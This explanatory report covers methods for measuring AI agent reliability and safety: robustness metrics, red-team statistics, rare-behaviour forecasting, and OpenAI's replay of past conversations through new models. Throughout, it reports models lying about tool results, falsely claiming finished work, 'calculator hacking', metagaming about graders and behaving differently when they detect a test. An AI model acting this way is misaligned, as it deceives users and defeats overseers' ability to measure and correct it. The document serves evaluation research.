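Data from a new source usually differ in many ways at once. To find out which differences matter, testers can keep the task the same and change one thing about how they present it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues did this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database.

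Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. The 165 questions they took from GAIA require searching the web, reading files or doing calculations, and an agent can reach an answer in many ways. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

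A preprint from February 2026 covers 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. The later version for ICML, a machine learning conference, covers 15. It leaves out some of the older models and adds newer ones such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers ran each task five times and calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
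|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task agree on success or failure |
| | Action types | Whether the runs use a similar mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether the runs take those actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and other resource use vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
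| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Prompts | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
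| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

Each robustness metric uses the same formula:

robustness = min(A_changed / A_normal, 1)

Here A_normal is accuracy under ordinary conditions and A_changed is accuracy after the change. If the accuracy of the insurer's assistant fell from 95.8% to 91.0% on reworded requests, its prompt robustness would be 0.95. The overall robustness score is the average of the three metrics.

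The researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each task's instructions, imitating the abbreviations, typing errors and half-finished sentences of real users. For the environment metric, they changed details such as the names of data fields and the format of dates and times, so "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". For the fault metric, they made tools time out, return errors or send back incomplete data, with a 20% chance of a fault on each call.

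The fault test is milder than it seems, because the agent would see an error on only about 2% of its calls rather than 20%. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before it reports an error, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries therefore fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that makes ten calls would have roughly a 19% chance of seeing any error, which may help to explain why most models scored close to 1 on fault robustness. Most models also did well on the environment metric, but the researchers warn that the environment changes they tested cover only some of those that agents meet in use.

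Rewording revealed clearer differences between the models. According to the ICML version, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does limited damage on τ-bench because the agent has few valid actions, whereas on GAIA it can start the agent on the wrong search and affect every later step. An insurer whose assistant handles rewording well with a fixed menu of actions should therefore test rewording again before letting the assistant search freely.

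Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of the project's online dashboard, reports that the model completed 60.3% of the tasks. It scored 1.000 for faults, 0.894 for the environment and 0.872 for prompts, which average 0.922. If 60.3% is the normal accuracy in the formula, the prompt score means that accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points. That is equivalent to losing two of the 26 tasks completely, which is too few to conclude much about airline customers in general.

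A score of 0.9 means a loss of nine percentage points for an agent that starts at 90% accuracy, but only two for one that starts at 20%. An agent can score 1 while failing most of its tasks, as long as it fails just as often after the change. Gains on some tasks can also offset losses on others, leaving the score unchanged even though a customer who rewords a request may get a different result. The insurer would need both accuracy figures and the results for each task as well as the score.

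A fall in the prompt score may also be partly due to rewordings that changed a task's meaning. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep all the information in each task, but the filtering they describe removes only stray formatting and very short versions, so it wouldn't catch such changes.

### How far reliability rose with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. In the February preprint, accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models didn't change the general conclusion, as Princeton University's *Key Findings* still describes only small improvements in reliability after 24 months.

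An excerpt from the dashboard in Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* illustrates the difference. One agent had an accuracy of 20.0% and a reliability score of 0.76, while another had 74.7% and 0.80. Both are among the six most consistent agents on that benchmark, so they may not represent the rest.

The gain in reliability is small partly because of how the researchers defined reliability. They wanted to measure how an agent fails separately from how often, so their robustness formula divides by normal accuracy. An agent that doubled its accuracy in every condition would keep the same robustness score, although its users would be much better off. Still, the finding means that a buyer can't infer stability from a rise in accuracy.

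The ICML version is more specific about what improved, listing robustness on GAIA among the exceptions to the slow trend, along with predictability and safety on τ-bench. In *New Paper*, an earlier post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that performance "drops substantially" when they rephrase instructions. The ICML version is the better guide, since it reports small losses on one benchmark and large losses on the other for several models.

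The preprint's figures for outcome consistency also call for caution. Its formula divides the variance of a task's results by p(1 − p), where p is the task's success rate, and subtracts the result from 1. With five runs that can only succeed or fail, the ratio is 0 if all the runs agree and 1.25 if they don't, regardless of how many succeed. The formula as printed therefore mainly counts the tasks on which every run had the same result. The post's range of 30% to 75% comes from the preprint and may not be comparable with later scores.

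The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide rare but serious violations. On τ-bench, for example, GPT-5.2 broke a rule in about 5% of tasks, and these violations had an average severity of 0.625 on a scale where 1 is the worst. Its safety score was still 0.968, because the score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. A language model judged the violations, which adds another source of error.

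The researchers also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and that other software might give different results. Where they could, they set the models to choose their most likely output each time, so agents with more random settings might be less consistent. They say in the post that they chose the metrics before running the experiments, so the results couldn't influence the choice. They concede that reliability might stop mattering if accuracy became high enough, but for high-stakes autonomous work they put that level at 99.9% to 99.999%.

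On GAIA, robustness had no clear relation to task difficulty, and models that coped with changes on easy tasks tended to cope on hard ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, testers could use experiments on easy tasks to learn about untested hard ones, which take more work to build and score. Two benchmarks are not enough to establish the pattern, however, and the experiments simulated natural variation and accidental faults but excluded deliberate attacks.

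### Searching for failures

Suppose the insurer claims that its assistant never approves a payment without checking the policy. A single confirmed counterexample refutes the claim, however the tester found it. If the tester finds none, the claim may still be false. How strongly the search supports the claim depends on how likely it was to find a counterexample if one existed.

The asymmetry applies to claims that something never happens. If the insurer claims only that failures are rare, finding one can support the claim. Suppose 520 random requests produce a single failure. At a failure rate of 1%, the tester would expect about five failures, and at 0.5%, between two and three, so the result favours the lower rate.

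*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives three conditions for inferring that a system is safe in use from a search that finds no failures. The test must be large enough to detect the failures that matter, its inputs must represent those in deployment, and the system's success must extend beyond the inputs tested.

For the size of the test, the calculation compares an unacceptable failure rate p₁ with an acceptable one p₀. After n independent trials without a failure, the odds that the unacceptable rate is the true one change by a factor of

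((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking that failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. A run of 520 trials without a failure is 0.073 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it reduces the probability of the higher rate to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05% instead, the factor is 0.77 and the probability falls only to about 44%. The same result is therefore much weaker evidence when failures are rare.

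Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean trials that would make the unacceptable rate two, ten or 100 times less likely relative to an acceptable rate half as high:

| Unacceptable rate | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the evaluator initially considers the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the evaluator needs the last column. The paper uses 100,000 trials as an example of a practical limit. At a rate of 0.001%, even the weakest claim in the table would need more trials than that.

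Showing that a new version is better than an old one takes even more trials. With 520 prompts per version, a test has only a 22.6% chance of detecting that the failure rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per version. The failure rates in these calculations are assumptions, and the paper doesn't claim that any model has them.

Repeated trials can look like more evidence than they are. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card gives only the number of such prompts, not the number of harmful responses. Readers can calculate a 95% interval for the share of such prompts (0.33% to 3.09%), but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

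To check whether test inputs represent deployment, the paper compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections for testing whether models give harmful replies, with 9,089 messages from real users. On a measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and about 0.06 with the users' messages. The collections therefore don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble messages from people trying to misuse a model, but according to the paper, there is no known large public collection of such messages to compare them with.

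A model may also pass the tested inputs but fail on others if it has learned to refuse certain wordings rather than the underlying requests. A tester can check this with new wordings of the same requests, and with kinds of attack that nobody used during development. If the model does worse on the new kinds of attack than on the old ones, it may also do worse on kinds that nobody has tried yet.

Skilled searchers adapt, and use each reply to decide what to try next. Their attempts are not independent, so the paper counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages. The strength of a clean campaign depends on two probabilities: q₁, that the campaign would find a failure in an unacceptable system, and q₀, that it would find one in an acceptable system. The odds of an unacceptable system then change by a factor of

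(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose the insurer hires a team whose campaigns find a failure in 90% of bad assistants and 10% of good ones. One clean campaign multiplies the odds that the assistant is bad by 0.11, reducing a 50% suspicion to 10%. Another team finds a failure in 90% of bad assistants but also in 85% of good ones. Its clean campaign multiplies the odds by 0.67, reducing the same suspicion only to 40%. Even five independent clean campaigns by the second team are slightly weaker evidence than one by the first. Companies often report how frequently attacks succeed, but that figure alone isn't enough to judge how well a search separates good systems from bad.

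To estimate q₁, the insurer could plant a failure in an assistant, give that assistant to the team, and repeat this with different teams and failures. The paper says laboratories often build such reference systems but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them. The estimate would be too high if the planted failures were easier to find than natural ones, or if the real assistant behaved better when it recognised a test. Estimating q₀ is harder, because somebody would have to know that the comparison assistant is acceptable.

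If the evaluator guesses the two probabilities, these calculations could make a weak search look more precise than it is. But they still show what evidence is missing. If a company reports only that experts spent 200 hours and found nothing, readers can't judge whether the experts would have found a problem if there was one.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

A test with no failures can still show that some requests came closer to causing one than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this information to forecast failures among far more requests than they had tested. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so each request has some probability of producing a given behaviour. The researchers estimated that probability for every request in a test and examined how the highest probabilities grew as they included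 more requests.

They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. If p is the probability for a request, the method works with the transformed score

−log(−log p)

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line at the high end. Researchers can fit that line to the highest scores in a small test and extend it to a larger number of requests.

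Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a false statement about a claim, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from nine to six. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in requests cuts it by a third. The riskiest of 10,000 would then have a chance of one in 10,000, and the riskiest of a million about one in 60. A tester who ran each of the original 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no false statements.

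Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviours that included giving dangerous chemical information and choosing actions that would increase a model's power. They found that the forecasts could predict how the risk grew over up to 1,000 times as many requests as in the original test. The forecasts use more information than the rule of three, which uses only the fact that no failure occurred.

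The method assumes that the line continues beyond the data, so it could miss a separate cause of failure that affects one request in 100,000 and doesn't show up in the scores of the first 1,000. It also assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. If the insurer started from the volunteers' logs, it would forecast the worst of a very large number of volunteers' requests, and if it started from adversarially selected prompts, the forecast would apply to future use made up of such prompts.

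### From the tested changes to later ones

Experiments under changed conditions support a forecast about new conditions only if the tested conditions are related to the new ones. This relation can be made precise by treating each change as a case drawn from a population of changes. Suppose the insurer operates through several hundred brokers, picks 20 at random, and finds that the assistant's accuracy stays within its limit for all of them. By the rule for clean trials, the insurer can then be 95% confident that accuracy would fall below the limit for less than about 14% of the brokers (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Testing 1,000 requests from each broker instead of 100 would measure accuracy for those 20 more precisely, but the insurer would learn little more about the rest.

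By this count, many experiments provide less evidence than their size suggests. The silver mine data included thousands of test windows but only one new person. Rabanser and colleagues used five rewordings of every task, but one model wrote them all from the same instructions, so they may share patterns of wording that real customers don't use. The insurer would learn more from rewordings by people of different ages, customers writing in a second language and several models than from more rewordings by a single author.

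The insurer usually has no list of future changes to sample from, so it has to argue that the tested changes resemble those to come. In the mine study, the configurations that did best with a new phone also tended to do best with a new person, with a rank correlation of 0.82 after the researchers excluded the inputs that always failed. But median precision was 0.80 with a new phone and 0.53 with a new person. A developer who had tested only new phones would have had a good idea of which configuration to choose, but would have greatly overestimated how well it would work with a new person. The two tests also weren't fully separate, since the new person carried a new phone.

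If the assistant has remained stable across many varied changes, the insurer therefore has reason to expect it to tolerate another change of a similar kind. That reason is stronger if the changes had different causes, some were more severe than the insurer expects in use, and the testers held back a few kinds until development was over. An assistant that has handled new brokers, misspelt messages and database errors will probably handle a new date format. The same results would provide little evidence about how it would perform in a year when most customers have their own AI agents write their claims, because none of the tests included a change like that.

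## Observation: replaying past use through a new model

In a controlled experiment, testers can only make changes that they have thought of. Customers have already sent the insurer thousands of requests that no tester would have invented, and the insurer can give those requests to a new assistant before releasing it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its version of this method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works and compares its forecasts with what happened after OpenAI released three models.

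### How the method works

To use the method, the insurer would pick a random customer message from last month's conversations with its old assistant. It would give the new assistant the conversation up to and including that message and have it write the next reply. After repeating this many thousands of times, the insurer would know how the new assistant responds to the old assistant's customers.

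OpenAI's procedure has five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to the sampled message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for every kind, and record how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
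5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step makes it possible to refute the forecast. Later use can't refute a benchmark score on its own, because the score implies no definite prediction about that use.

The replayed messages are a random sample of past messages only, so a request that customers first make next year had no chance of being selected. The company learns how the new model performs on cases from the current model's use, but not on the cases that releasing the new model will produce.

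The openings also contain the old model's replies. If the old model always asked for a policy number first and the new one wouldn't, the new one has to continue conversations it would never have produced. The new model also writes only one reply, so the insurer doesn't see how the customer would have reacted. Williams and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

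### The forecasts and the outcomes

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They forecast the behaviour of each of the three later models from conversations with the model before it.

They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished work. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies.

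The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after people had been using the model for weeks. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

A developer may first want to know whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. For nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers could compare the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. This gave 27 comparisons across three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven. Three of the six misses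 for the Challenging Prompts were ties on extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model gave any unsafe replies in the test.

In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the Challenging Prompts nine times, which is little better than chance. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it is more useful to know how often the simulation was right when it forecast a large change. By the paper's rounded rates, it forecast 12 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 and got the direction right in ten. The predicted sizes were less reliable. The simulation implied that unsafe replies about self-harm would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2, but the real rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0.

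OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also compared the forecast rates with the real ones. Across 60 pairs (20 behaviours for each of three releases), the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically come with a forecast of about 7 or 15.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others in every model. Any forecast that predicts high rates for the common behaviours and low rates for the rare ones will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

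Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this simple forecast. They scored each forecast rate p by

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where N is the number of real replies they graded and K is the number that showed the behaviour. A lower score is better, and a forecast does badly if it treats something as nearly impossible and it then happens often. The simulation had the better score on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if neither forecast were really better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three.

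The average hides large successes and large failures, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

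The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. A developer who assumed no change would have missed this increase. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, and they became more common. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it has searched for something, was 21 times as common as predicted.

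The simulation did better than the simple forecast on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the nine whose rates changed less. The researchers suggest that the simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when there is little change to detect. A developer could use last month's rates as the starting point and treat a large simulated change as a reason to investigate.

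The statistical comparison with the Challenging Prompts is less reliable than the count of directions. To get forecast rates from those prompts, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of content to just three earlier models. The simulation had the better score on six of nine kinds, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers had corrected a programming error after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result should not count as confirmation. They also corrected a copying error that had made the simple forecast look worse than it was. Both corrections weakened the case for their method, and they published the results from before and after the corrections.

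### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because the conversations have changed. Once the new model was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by replaying its own conversations through it. The total error is then the product of two factors:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate on replayed new conversations) × (rate on replayed new conversations / forecast)

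Suppose the insurer forecasts 20 false statements per 100,000 requests, but the real rate is 60. It then replays the new assistant's own conversations and finds a rate of 24. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 24/20, or 1.2. The remaining factor of 60/24, or 2.5, must come from the replay, because the assistant and the conversations are the same as in real use. Perhaps the replay used a copy of the claims database that never returned errors.

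For GPT-5.4, the imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, and they say they have since fixed this.

A company can look for faults of this kind before a release by replaying the current model's conversations through that same model and comparing the resulting rates with the known ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on that model's testing, includes this comparison for GPT-5.4. The replayed rates differed from the real ones, and the company called the replay system "still experimental" and its biases "sometimes significant". The check could also miss a fault that affects only the new model, for example because it relies on a tool that the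 old one rarely used.

The second factor measures the effect of moving from the old model's cases to the new model's. It was at most about 2.5 for 20 behaviours, which is encouraging for anyone forecasting from past use. But this result comes from one release, in which a similar model replaced its predecessor in the same product after a few months. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

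Conversations vary even when the model stays the same. The researchers compared weekly rates and found that the median variation within a single deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions during a deployment. The researchers suggest using only the most recent conversations, although they sampled from a longer period themselves.

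*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a case in which the kind of use changed. OpenAI gave some of its staff a model trained to work on a task for a long time. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Some failures become possible only after hours of unsupervised work, and a company can't discover them by replaying conversations in which a model wrote one reply and waited.

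### A public sample that was two to three years old

Only OpenAI can sample ChatGPT's conversations at random. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed conversations from WildChat to find out whether outsiders could use a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers gathered them by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish what people wrote.

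WildChat is a convenience sample. Its users volunteered, knew that others would read their messages, and were talking to much weaker models. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 conversations from it at random, but their sample still has WildChat's biases. About two thirds of these conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

They replayed these conversations through five OpenAI models and used the results to forecast the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the forecasts with the models' real rates. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 11. With an error that size, a forecast of 11 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from 1 to 121 per 100,000. Because the rates covered four orders of magnitude, this is accurate enough to tell very common misbehaviour from very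 rare misbehaviour, but it is far too rough to show that a rate is below a chosen limit.

Most forecasts were closer than that. For the three models in both studies, Williams and colleagues report that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

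Errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to be working in the background, as for the rest. Since nearly all the forecasts were within a factor of 11, a few very large errors probably account for most of that difference. The researchers suggest that the old conversations contain too little tool use and long, many-step work, where these failures occur.

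This pattern fits the conditions for reweighting. People still ask for recipes, essays and advice much as they did in 2023, so the old sample overlaps with current use for ordinary conversation. The new model's own behavior shows up in its replies. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the WildChat replay at about its real rate, although no model in the original conversations had done it. The overlap condition fails for work that the old sample hardly contains.

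The volunteers' logs could therefore help the insurer estimate how often the assistant misstates a policy's start date, but not how it handles rare requests missing from the logs. Sheahan and Carroll could measure the error in forecasts made from WildChat because they worked at OpenAI and could compare the forecasts with its private data. An outsider who replays WildChat through another company's model has no real rates to compare with, and the size of the error may be different for that model.

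Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its reply. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader can hardly tell that a model hid its doubts if those doubts appear only in the chain of thought.

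Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies, and had an OpenAI model judge which replies were misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two methods ranked those 11 almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This may be because behaviour in ordinary conversations partly predicts behaviour in extreme ones. But they say common faults, such as poor instruction following, may instead determine both rankings, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare and serious failures. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

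### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A test is valid only if the system behaves in the test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition (correct or not) that it is being tested, can break that link. Suppose the insurer's assistant invents the status of a claim in 5% of replies, but in only 1% when it takes the conversation for a test. If it recognises every test question, the insurer will measure 1%. If it takes only 5% of replayed conversations for tests, the insurer will measure

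0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 5% = 4.8%

The real rate will also be 4.8% if the assistant mistakes the same share of real conversations for tests. The forecast can therefore be valid even if the replay arouses some suspicion, as long as real use arouses about as much.

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real, replayed and conventional test conversations in three ways. They gave each complete conversation to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it was a test. They had a monitor search the chain of thought for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how somebody might grade or supervise the work.

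| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00% | 0.000% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0.000% | 1.46% |

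The replayed conversations were close to the real ones on the first measure and within a factor of 2.6 on the other two. The copy of GPT-5.2 identified nearly every conventional test, largely from obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for homework help.

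These results are good evidence that most replayed conversations don't look artificial, but the measures are incomplete. The first shows what a model can work out when someone asks, not what it considers while answering a customer. The other two detect suspicion only if the model writes it down. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) reports that metagaming in one test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between a late stage of o3's training and the released model. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down.

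Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that did a lot of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models' beliefs about what the test was measuring helped explain the difference. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for ranking models even though the rates were wrong. The insurer therefore can't correct a conventional test by assuming that every true failure rate is higher than the measured one.

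Newer models may be better at detecting when they are being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The close match between replayed and real conversations was found for GPT-5.2, and a model with greater evaluation awareness might detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

### Replaying the work of agents

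These differences are hardest to avoid with agents. Replaying a chat requires little more than its text, but an agent that writes software may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. The files have usually changed by the time of the replay. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with a coding agent. When the new model tried to run a command, the imitator wrote the response the command would probably have produced. To make these responses realistic, the researchers gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

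They then showed a third model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids, and 49.5% when it had all of them, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. The researchers had adjusted the imitator over eight rounds to fool this kind of judge while making the judge stricter, so a different or stronger judge might still spot the simulation. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation, and that it will have to keep checking its forecasts against live use as models get better at detecting simulations.

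OpenAI used the method again on GPT-5.5, replaying staff coding sessions, and estimated that the model was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several ways, nearly all minor. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the replay for GPT-5.6 Sol showed behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one coding task in 400, more than for GPT-5.5. A developer can act on such an estimate before release, but the sessions came from OpenAI's staff, whose work may differ greatly from that of its customers.

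### What the rates leave out

The ChatGPT study excluded business accounts, other companies' software that uses OpenAI's models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The researchers applied these exclusions to both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the forecasts could closely match the outcomes and still differ from the rates in the excluded traffic.

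Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome has a similar effect. If GPT-5 Thinking misses half of all fabricated facts, the forecast and the measured outcome can both be 100 per 100,000 when the true rate is 200. Their agreement then shows only that the forecast predicted the grader's later verdicts. The insurer could correct the rates by having experts check a random sample of replies, as in prediction-powered inference. To check for deception, the experts would also need a chain of thought that accurately reflects the model's reasoning.

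Measuring rare failures requires other methods. OpenAI says that the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. If no failures appeared in that replay, we could conclude only, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is probably below three per million. Williams and colleagues propose replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause problems and reweighting the results, but this can't reveal failures that no past conversation would provoke.

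The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one known success. It would have found calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, but the researchers showed this only after the release, and the behaviour was common. For GPT-5.4, they searched real conversations after release and found nothing new. They concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. This conclusion assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the search finds anything that appears ten times in 700,000 conversations. One known success is weak evidence that the search is that reliable.

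No outside group appears to have repeated the main test, which requires private conversations from before and after a release. OpenAI chose the behaviours, wrote the grading instructions, ran the replay and judged the result. An independent auditor could hold the frozen forecasts and grade a random sample of later conversations without running the simulation.

The study also measured misbehaviour, which only partly reflects competence. A model that fabricates facts or falsely claims to have finished a task has failed to do what its user expected, but a model may be competent at writing hateful content on request. OpenAI says developers could use the method to forecast any property of a model in use, but its published tests do not include the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Before relying on a forecast of accuracy, the insurer would need to grade its replayed replies for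 accuracy, which requires knowledge of each customer's policy, and report the results separately for routine, unusual and rare requests.

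## Observation: records of systems in service

Once a system is in use, its operator can record how it handled real cases and what happened afterwards. The insurer no longer has to imitate its claims database or leave out customers' reactions, as it did when it replayed past conversations. It can draw a random sample of last month's requests and have experts check the replies. This gives a sound estimate of how well the version then running performed last month.

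The records may be incomplete even for last month. Some outcomes arrive late or never, and the operator sees only the cases in which someone chose to use the system.

### Missing outcomes and selective use

Suppose the insurer's staff receive 100,000 requests and decide which ones to pass to the assistant. They pass on all 90,000 routine requests, half of the 9,000 unusual ones and none of the 1,000 rare ones. If the assistant gets 98% of the routine and 80% of the unusual requests right, as before, it answers 91,800 of 94,500 correctly, or 97.1%. If the insurer then let it handle every request, its accuracy would fall to 95.8%, although the assistant hadn't changed.

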